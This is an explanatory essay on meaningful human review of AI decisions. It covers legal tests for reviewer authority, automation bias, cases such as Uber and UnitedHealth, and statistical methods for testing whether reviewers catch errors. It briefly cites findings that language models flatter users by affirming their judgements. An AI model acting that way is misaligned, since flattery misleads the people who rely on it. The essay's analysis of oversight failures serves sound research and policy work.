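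A full second review takes 12 minutes, so the office doesn't have time to do one for all 382 accepted recommendations. A second checker could review only the first reviewer's overrides, which would take about three and a half hours a day. The first reviewer makes 17.6 overrides a day, of which 7.6 are wrong, so the second checker would find a mistake in more than four out of ten. But this can't catch any of the 10 errors that the first reviewer accepted, and reviewers may stop overriding if only their overrides are checked. The office should therefore include some accepted recommendations, starting with those that would stop somebody's payment, and not tell the second checker which ones the first reviewer accepted.

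## Give reviewers the authority to refuse, as the law requires

In the invented benefits office, a second clerk who phones the man with the two missed appointments will learn that he was in hospital. He will keep his payment only if one of the clerks can refuse the AI's recommendation and have that refusal take effect. Several laws now require reviewers to have that authority, though they define it differently. Whether reviewers use it depends largely on how their employer treats people who refuse.

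### Token review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

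Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if staff routinely apply a computed result without any real influence on it. Having somebody click "approve" is therefore not enough to avoid that classification. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Article 22 may change, because the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments agreed on their position in October 2026 but must still settle the final text with the European Parliament.

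### A credit score and a blocked account

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation, since the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to give one.

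Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take this to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. An office therefore cannot rely on a job description that gives its clerks the final decision. But the ruling leaves open how much influence is too much. Clerks who carefully check an AI that is right 99% of the time will also accept nearly all its recommendations. To show that they are not just drawing on the AI's answer, the office would need evidence of what else they looked at.

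Drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that at least two employees had to agree on each deactivation, and a lower court sided with the company. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found, for several of the drivers, that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Worker Info Exchange, a group that supported the drivers, said that staff in Kraków made the decisions without giving the drivers a hearing.

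In a later, simpler case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, after a complaint from a French human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that software had deactivated drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, without any human involvement. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

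Uber is appealing. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the company calls the amount disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. Hennis, who writes for a training company, adds that when an organisation buys its AI, the supplier can take on the testing and documentation, but the organisation that decides about the person still has to provide the reviewer.

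### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act covers AI systems it classes as high-risk, and divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the law as amended in July 2026, sets out the provider's part. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

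- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely, such as live facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include many of the most likely uses.

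The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers who have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which matters to anyone who later wants to know how a review went.

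None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented office were in the EU and made no significant design changes to its current system, it could wait until 2030, but it would have to comply with the GDPR in the meantime.

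### Britain and California

Britain has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The articles do not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets the government do so by regulation.

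The new articles generally allow significant automated decisions, provided people can find out about them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If the benefits office were in Britain and its AI used the man's hospital letter, those limits would apply, and the office would need his explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. The limits might not apply if the AI never read the letter.

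California's privacy regulator has more specific rules, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology counts as substantially replacing it if no human is involved. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply from 1 January 2027.

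A business can't easily satisfy this definition with a bare signature, because the reviewer has to do the analysis, not just be free to do it. The definition also gives businesses a reason to claim that their reviewers do the analysis, since a business with enough human involvement falls outside the rules and doesn't have to offer people notice or a way to opt out. Green makes a similar complaint about policies that restrict only "solely" automated decisions, although California at least defines what the human must do.

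### The duty to inquire

An older test in English public law, still in use, requires officials to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock formulated it in a case about the education secretary's 1976 order that Tameside, a council near Manchester, go ahead with a school reform its newly elected majority had dropped. The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful.

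The law firm Browne Jacobson applies this to councils that use AI. A council that cannot explain where an AI's inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to show that it informed itself properly. In the benefits office's case, the argument would be that if officials read only a summary by the system that proposed stopping the man's payment, none of them took reasonable steps to find out why he missed his appointments.

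The argument is plausible, but it comes from a law firm applying an old rule, not from a court ruling about AI. Claimants would also find it hard to win, because courts let the official decide how much to inquire and step in only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient. An office that reads summaries for 400 people a day might persuade a judge that relying on them was reasonable, at least until appeals showed that the summaries often left out letters.

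### Authority, competence, information and time

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | To change the decision | Enough to change the decision | All the relevant data | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To override the output and stop the system | Necessary competence and training | Enough to interpret the output and notice faults | Perhaps part of "necessary support" |
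| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not mentioned |
| California's rules | To make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not mentioned |
| Tameside duty | Belongs to the official who decides | Not defined | Whatever reasonable steps would produce | Not mentioned |

The last column is the weak point. An employer can't expect to satisfy a regulator if its procedures deny reviewers any authority, but it can give them full authority and only two minutes per case. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an EDPS checklist, does add time and independence to what a reviewer needs. However, the checklist is addressed to EU institutions and isn't a statute.

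A time requirement may still follow from the other requirements. A reviewer who has to consider all the relevant data cannot do so in 2.1 minutes if reading the file takes 12. A claimant's lawyer could make this argument using only the number of staff and the number of decisions.

### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The AI Act refers explicitly to automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. But they doubt that anybody can enforce the Act's duty on automation bias as written.

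One difficulty is that Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, when the deployer also affects that bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and what reviewers have to answer for. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a similar duty under Article 26, because "necessary competence" should include knowing about automation bias. They describe this reading as plausible, but a court might not accept it.

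Proving a breach is a bigger difficulty, because awareness is a state of mind and a provider could claim that a paragraph in the manual met its duty. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that claim because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think evidence that automation bias occurred could show that the provider failed. But lawsuits usually concern one decision or a few, and a reviewer who accepts a single wrong recommendation may have been biased, badly informed or unlucky. Establishing a bias takes many decisions, preferably in an experiment, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect re-enacting a review for a court to cost too much. That leaves expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

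The parties may not even agree on which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's measure, but a reviewer may reasonably think it fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. Nobody can show that bias led the reviewer to the wrong decision without first establishing what the right one was.

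This problem is less serious for the benefits office, where a payslip or a hospital letter often settles the matter. The cost of experiments is also less of an obstacle for an employer than for a court, because the employer can test its reviewers on closed cases before anyone sues.

A stricter duty could have side effects. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers who fear liability for automation bias may design systems that encourage too many overrides, which would harm deployers and the people affected. They would prefer technical standards that refer to the current state of research on all the relevant biases, so that the requirements change with the evidence. They also identify a loophole that sometimes lets a provider declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.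 Article 14 then doesn't apply, even though the system may still influence the assessment through automation bias.

Even perfect awareness might achieve little, since neither warnings nor training did much for the students in Skitka's experiments.

### The one per cent target

A reviewer can have formal authority and be afraid to use it. The most detailed allegations of this kind concern UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, STAT, 2023) reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, tightened from an earlier target of 3%.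 Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average rather than to each patient, staff could have given one patient two more days only by taking two days from others. Either way, the target would have rewarded staff for agreeing with the prediction whether or not it suited the patient.

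UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff, families and care providers plan for what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the terms of the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients' families have sued. In February 2025 a federal judge let their claims for breach of contract proceed and dismissed most of the others, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

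Patients win over 90% of their appeals, but this does not show that the algorithm is wrong more than 90% of the time, as the families also claim. By the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they probably have the strongest cases. The target would be objectionable even if the algorithm were very accurate, because employees could not have corrected its remaining errors without missing the target.

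### What reviewers have to answer for

The obvious remedy is to hold reviewers accountable for getting decisions right. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced errors of both omission and commission, but accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not. An office that reports each clerk's cases per hour holds its clerks accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

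Telling people that they are accountable does not always work. In the same group's 1998 study of airline pilots, pilots whom the researchers made accountable did no better than the rest. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Professional pilots presumably already take responsibility for their flights, so an experimenter's instructions add little. The link between feeling accountable and checking more may also just mean that careful pilots do both.

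Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, helps explain why the results differ. People think more self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they decided, and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and staff with a 1% target know what their manager wants.

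In the benefits office, a senior caseworker could pick a few decisions a week, both acceptances and overrides, and ask the reviewer to explain how they reached each one. The caseworker should not say beforehand which answer they favour. It would be unfair to discipline a reviewer for an error in a case they had no means of judging, and it would teach other reviewers little except to avoid attention.

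### Teaching junior pilots to challenge captains

Airlines have spent decades on the problem of people who see an error but don't insist on correcting it. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators blamed the captain for not watching the fuel and not responding to what his crew told him about it. They also found that the other two crew members had either not understood how urgent the fuel shortage was or not conveyed their concern to him.

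In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew error. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, so the person who should have objected was usually a subordinate.

Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker, 1996) compared ways of teaching people to speak up. Lectures and demonstrations improved attitudes, but people became more assertive in practice only when they had rehearsed speaking up and received feedback. Reviews of the wider training also find better attitudes and behaviour in simulators. It is harder to establish whether the training has prevented accidents, because accidents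 are rare and flying has become safer for many other reasons.

Attempts to copy the training have had mixed results. In a randomised experiment, Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave some practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who had attended the workshop spoke up no more than those who had not. The workshop was short and did not change the hierarchy in the participants' own hospitals.

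A benefits office could have reviewers practise refusing a recommendation while a colleague plays an impatient manager. The cockpit comparison is imperfect because clerks are unlikely to fear the software. They may fear the person who bought it or whose targets depend on it, so managers need the captains' training in accepting challenges at least as much as clerks need the junior crew's training in raising them.

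### Colleagues, managers and the people affected

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that researchers and lawmakers focus too much on one person and one machine. Drawing on organisational sociology, Banks claims that professionals develop expertise by dealing with other people, and that the quality of oversight depends on those relationships, including those with fellow users of the system, its developers and the people the decisions affect.

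Banks worries that AI will weaken the first kind. A clerk who can ask a confident assistant may stop asking a colleague, who is more likely to disagree. A study Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred models that did this. Developers, meanwhile, can learn from reviewers where the tool fails, but only if the two groups talk.

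Banks does not test this argument, but it fits the differences in practice between the Polish job centres. It also explains why Uber's reviewers could agree with each other and still fail to persuade the court. The reviewers had apparently not spoken to the drivers, who knew things about their own trips that were not available to the fraud software.

Managers matter too, since they decide what happens to a clerk who says no. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. A manager can reduce this fear by treating a reasonable but mistaken override like any other honest error.

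Close relationships can make a second check less independent, a risk that Banks's argument makes easy to overlook. Reviewers should therefore record their answers separately and discuss the difficult cases afterwards.

### Signs that authority is missing

If overrides need a supervisor's approval and acceptances do not, reviewers have less authority than the procedure suggests. DLA Piper warns that this imbalance can quietly turn a tool that supports decisions into one that makes them. Even so, the screeners in Allegheny County set aside "mandatory" labels in a third of cases, although they needed approval to do so. The office should therefore record how often supervisors turn down overrides and how long they take to answer. It could also remove the imbalance by requiring a second signature for every decision that stops a payment, whether or not the AI recommended stopping it.

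Targets for agreement are worse, because they cap the number of errors that reviewers can catch. Suppose the invented office, where 20 of each day's 400 recommendations are wrong, expects its reviewers to agree with the AI 98% of the time. They can then make only 8 overrides a day, so they can catch at most 40% of the errors, even if every override is right. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who makes 17.6 overrides a day, would have to drop more than half of them. If a fault pushed the AI's error rate to 30%, reviewers could still make only 8 overrides a day and would catch at most 7% of the 120 errors. A minimum number of overrides, such as Hennis's suggestion that reviewers should reach a different outcome often enough to prove that they can, would be no better, because reviewers of a very accurate AI would have to invent disagreements to meet it.

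The third sign is that nobody who sees the errors can stop the system. In 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to adjust grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The government withdrew the adjusted grades within days, after students protested in the streets.

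DLA Piper suggests asking who has the authority to pause the system and how quickly they can do it. In the benefits office, any reviewer who finds three similar errors in a day might be allowed to hold all recommendations of that kind. Payments would continue during the hold, and a named manager would have to find the cause by the next morning or keep the hold in place.

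## Test whether the review works

Reviewers with the authority to refuse a recommendation may still miss most of the wrong ones. Managers often judge reviewers by their override rate, because the software counts overrides automatically. A low override rate can sometimes prove that a review doesn't work, although no override rate can prove that it does.

### What the override rate can rule out

As before, let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Let o be the share of all outputs that reviewers override. Every override is either a caught error or a false override, so

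o = ec + (1 − e)f

The last term can't be negative, so ec is at most o, which gives

c ≤ o/e

Suppose the AI in the invented benefits office gets 5% of its recommendations wrong, or 20 of the day's 400, and reviewers override 0.5%, or 2. They catch at most 10% of the errors, even if they say they review carefully.

This limit is useful only when overrides are rarer than errors. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. If VioGén is wrong in 20% of cases, the officers correct at most a quarter of its errors. If it is wrong in 5% or fewer, they could be correcting all of them.

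A high override rate is no more reassuring, because every override could be a false one.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is fair only over a long period. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, about 37% of batches of 100 cases contain no errors, so even a perfect reviewer would override nothing in them.

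### Measure the AI's error rate first

The office should estimate the error rate from a random sample of, say, 400 recommendations that reviewers have already handled. Experienced caseworkers decide these cases again from the full file, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The office can't use the reviewers' overrides for this estimate because they leave out the errors the reviewers missed.

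If the AI was wrong in 20 of the 400 cases, its error rate is 5%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. If reviewers override 0.5% of outputs, they catch between 7% and 17% of errors even if every override is correct. At half an hour a case, the sample takes 200 hours to review.

The caseworkers will also be wrong if the hospital letter never reached the office, so somebody should phone a few claimants. If the rules allow more than one answer, for example because wages can be averaged over three months or twelve, the office should leave the case out of the error count.

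### Plant errors among the ordinary cases

Twenty errors are too few to measure a catch rate. If reviewers had caught 10 of them, the margin would be plus or minus 22 points. Planted cases provide more errors. If each of the office's two reviewers gets one a day, the office has 60 results after six weeks. Suppose the reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 50%, and the usual formula for a 95% margin gives

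1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/60) = 0.13

The true rate is therefore probably between 37% and 63%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many cases. Each reviewer's rate is based on only 30 cases, so its margin is 18 points, which is too wide for ranking or disciplining anyone. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% between two screen designs takes almost 400 planted errors for each design.

Planted errors can also be too easy. If an office takes them from successful appeals, it is using errors that somebody noticed, and the unnoticed ones are probably harder to catch. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can reveal this, although he designed it to test whether a checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks. It divides the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors from another source. If the office's reviewers missed 15 of the 20 real errors in the random sample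 and 30 of the 60 planted ones, their miss rates are 75% and 50%, and the ratio is 1.5. This figure is rough because there are so few real errors, but the office should suspect that the planted ones make its reviewers look better than they are, and replace the easiest with errors from the random sample.

Reviewers may learn to recognize planted files, perhaps because a changed name doesn't match an old reference number. The office should also plant some correct recommendations, prepared in the same way, so that reviewers can't assume a file that looks planted contains an error. Afterwards it can ask reviewers to guess which files were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the measured catch rate is higher than their catch rate for real errors.

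Using copies of closed cases and blocking payment changes keeps planted errors from interrupting anyone's payments. A conscientious reviewer may still phone the claimant, so the phone number in a planted file should lead to a colleague who knows about the test. One person should keep a list of the planted cases and remove them from the office's statistics and from any data used to train the AI. Reviewers should know that the office plants cases, but not which ones.

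### Compare the review with the AI alone and with people alone

The random sample also gives the false override rate. If reviewers overrode about 2% of its 380 correct recommendations, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. With a catch rate of 50%, the office would expect 17.6 wrong decisions a day with review, compared with 20 from the AI alone. But the margins of error on the catch rate and the false override rate together make that estimate uncertain by about 6 in either direction, so six weeks of planted cases and 200 hours of rechecking would not show whether review reduces errors.

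The office can find out with less work by rechecking overrides. By the break-even condition, review reduces the number of errors if more than half of all overrides are right. The reviewers in this example make 17.6 overrides a day, or about 350 in a month of 20 working days. If caseworkers recheck all of them, which takes about 175 hours, and find 200 right, the share is 57%, plus or minus 5 points. That is just enough to conclude that the review helps. Rechecking overrides doesn't measure the errors reviewers accepted, so the office still needs the planted cases to estimate how many get through.

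To compare the review with people working alone, the office can hide the AI's recommendation in a random half of the planted cases. Suppose reviewers decide 80% of the cases correctly without the recommendation but catch only 50% of the errors when they see it. Then they can do the work, but the recommendation is misleading them. If they get 50% right either way, hiding the recommendation won't help, and the office should look at their training, the documents they have and the time per case.

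### Two reviewers with the same override rate

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight using signal detection theory, a theory of how people distinguish a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from noise. It separates two things that an override rate combines. Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold is how wrong an output has to look before the reviewer intervenes.

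In the standard version, every output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

sensitivity = z(c) − z(f)

threshold = −z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, as the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV does. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold is the distance from the centre of the curve for correct outputs to the point where the reviewer starts overriding. Both are in standard deviations.

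Suppose two reviewers each go through the same 400 closed cases, 20 of which contain an error, and each overrides 20.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) |
| False overrides, out of 380 | 8 (2.1%) | 18 (4.7%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.25 + 2.03 = 2.3 | −1.28 + 1.67 = 0.4 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Wrong decisions left | 16 | 36 |

A and B both override 5% of recommendations, but A's overrides reduce the number of errors, while B's almost double it. B is already more willing to intervene than A. Telling B to be more critical would make things worse, because at B's sensitivity, catching 60% of the errors would mean overriding about 170 correct recommendations. B needs better evidence, more time or more knowledge of the rules.

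Telling A to intervene more might be reasonable. With B's threshold, A would catch about 15 errors instead of 12 and make 18 false overrides instead of 8. That would increase the total harm if both mistakes are equally harmful, but reduce it if a missed error does five times as much harm as a false override. Instructions and incentives can change a reviewer's threshold, and a target for agreeing with the AI would raise it.

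The bell curves are an assumption. A single figure for sensitivity can also hide differences between kinds of error. A might be excellent at spotting wrong wages but have no sensitivity to missing letters, so the office should calculate sensitivity separately for each kind of error.

For Langer, Baum and Schlicker, oversight is effective only if reviewers detect errors and their interventions work. The office should follow some overrides through to the payment system to see whether the money goes out. Ghanem recommends drills in which people stop the system and somebody records how long it takes.

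### Test what reviewers know about the file

Asking reviewers whether they had enough information is no use, as the school-merger experiment showed. A better test is to ask them for something the office can check.

Take 20 closed files. In ten of them, remove a document that matters or choose a case where the AI failed to read one. After the reviewer has decided each case, ask two questions:

- Which document that could change this decision is missing from the file?
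- Which documents in the file did the AI not read?

The next step is to compare the answers with the original file and the system's record of what it processed. If a reviewer names 3 of the 10 missing documents but rates the information as adequate in 9 of those 10 cases, the reviewer doesn't know what is missing. The 10 complete files matter as well, because a reviewer who answers "a medical letter" every time would otherwise score well.

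The questions should come after the decision, because asking them first would probably make reviewers search the file more carefully than usual. Nobody seems to have tested these exact questions, but they resemble the "awareness checkpoints" the EDPS recommends, which use simulated faults or short questions about a scenario to test how well reviewers understand the situation.

### What logs and written reasons can show

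Like an override rate, a time log can rule out a real review. If reading the shortest file takes two minutes and half of all decisions took 20 seconds, nobody read the files for those decisions first. A long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while on the phone. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and watching the length of the queue.

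Written reasons are useful when they refer to something specific. If a reviewer writes that the payslip shows regular wages, a colleague can check the payslip. But a good reason may not be the reviewer's own, or may have come to them only after they decided, as with the analysts who repeated the agent's arguments. Planted cases can help test written reasons too. If reviewers write "payslip checked" as often when they miss a planted wage error as when they catch one, the phrase is worthless as evidence.

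Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same problem for regulators. An auditor can cheaply work through a checklist, with items such as whether reviewers have heard of automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Testing whether reviewers detect errors is more convincing, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply in another workplace. They also warn that an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards. One solution they consider is to run experiments where a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient, because a review process could pass every item without catching any errors. Testing with sixty planted cases takes 12 hours of reviewers' time, which even a small office can probably spare.

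### When to relax the review

A one-year pilot in Utah lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, the AI prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its prescriptions afterwards, every day. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

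If the AI's error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n patients is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. So 100 patients without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. The table gives the chance of at least one error.

| True error rate | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
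| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

The first stage would thus almost certainly include an error if the AI got one prescription in 20 wrong, but probably not if it got one in 1,000 wrong. These figures also assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. To learn what share they catch, the pilot would have to test them, for example with planted errors in prescriptions that never reach a patient. The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors to do statistical validation, and they could run this test.

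Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, which is equivalent to an override rate below 4%. This doesn't show who was right when clinicians disagreed with the AI, or how many wrong recommendations they agreed with.

An error rate of 3% may be tolerable here because the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic is riskier, since its AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians are to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Those 1,250 patients average 6.5 per drug, far too few to show that the AI handles any one drug safely. Medical Economics' *Utah's AI prescription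 pilot survives pushback* (2026) reports that five months into the pilot, a physician was still signing every renewal.

The weekly samples in Nolla's last stage are instead meant to detect whether the AI gets worse. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and a fault raised the error rate to 10%, the first week's sample would have a 12% chance of containing no errors. Checking another 500 prescriptions would take 25 weeks.

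Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law from November that would count a review as meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not qualify. Neither would a check by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. A system that prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Nolla's.

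Before it sees any results, the benefits office should decide what would justify relaxing its review. Suppose it will accept an error rate of 1% for one kind of recommendation. It then needs about 300 independently decided cases with no errors, or about 630 if two are wrong. It could start with recommendations to continue a payment, because it can usually correct those later. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion for letting a machine act alone. If the office wrongly stops a payment, someone can lose their home before anybody notices the mistake. If the supplier replaces the model, the old results no longer apply, and the office should return to full review until it has tested the new one.
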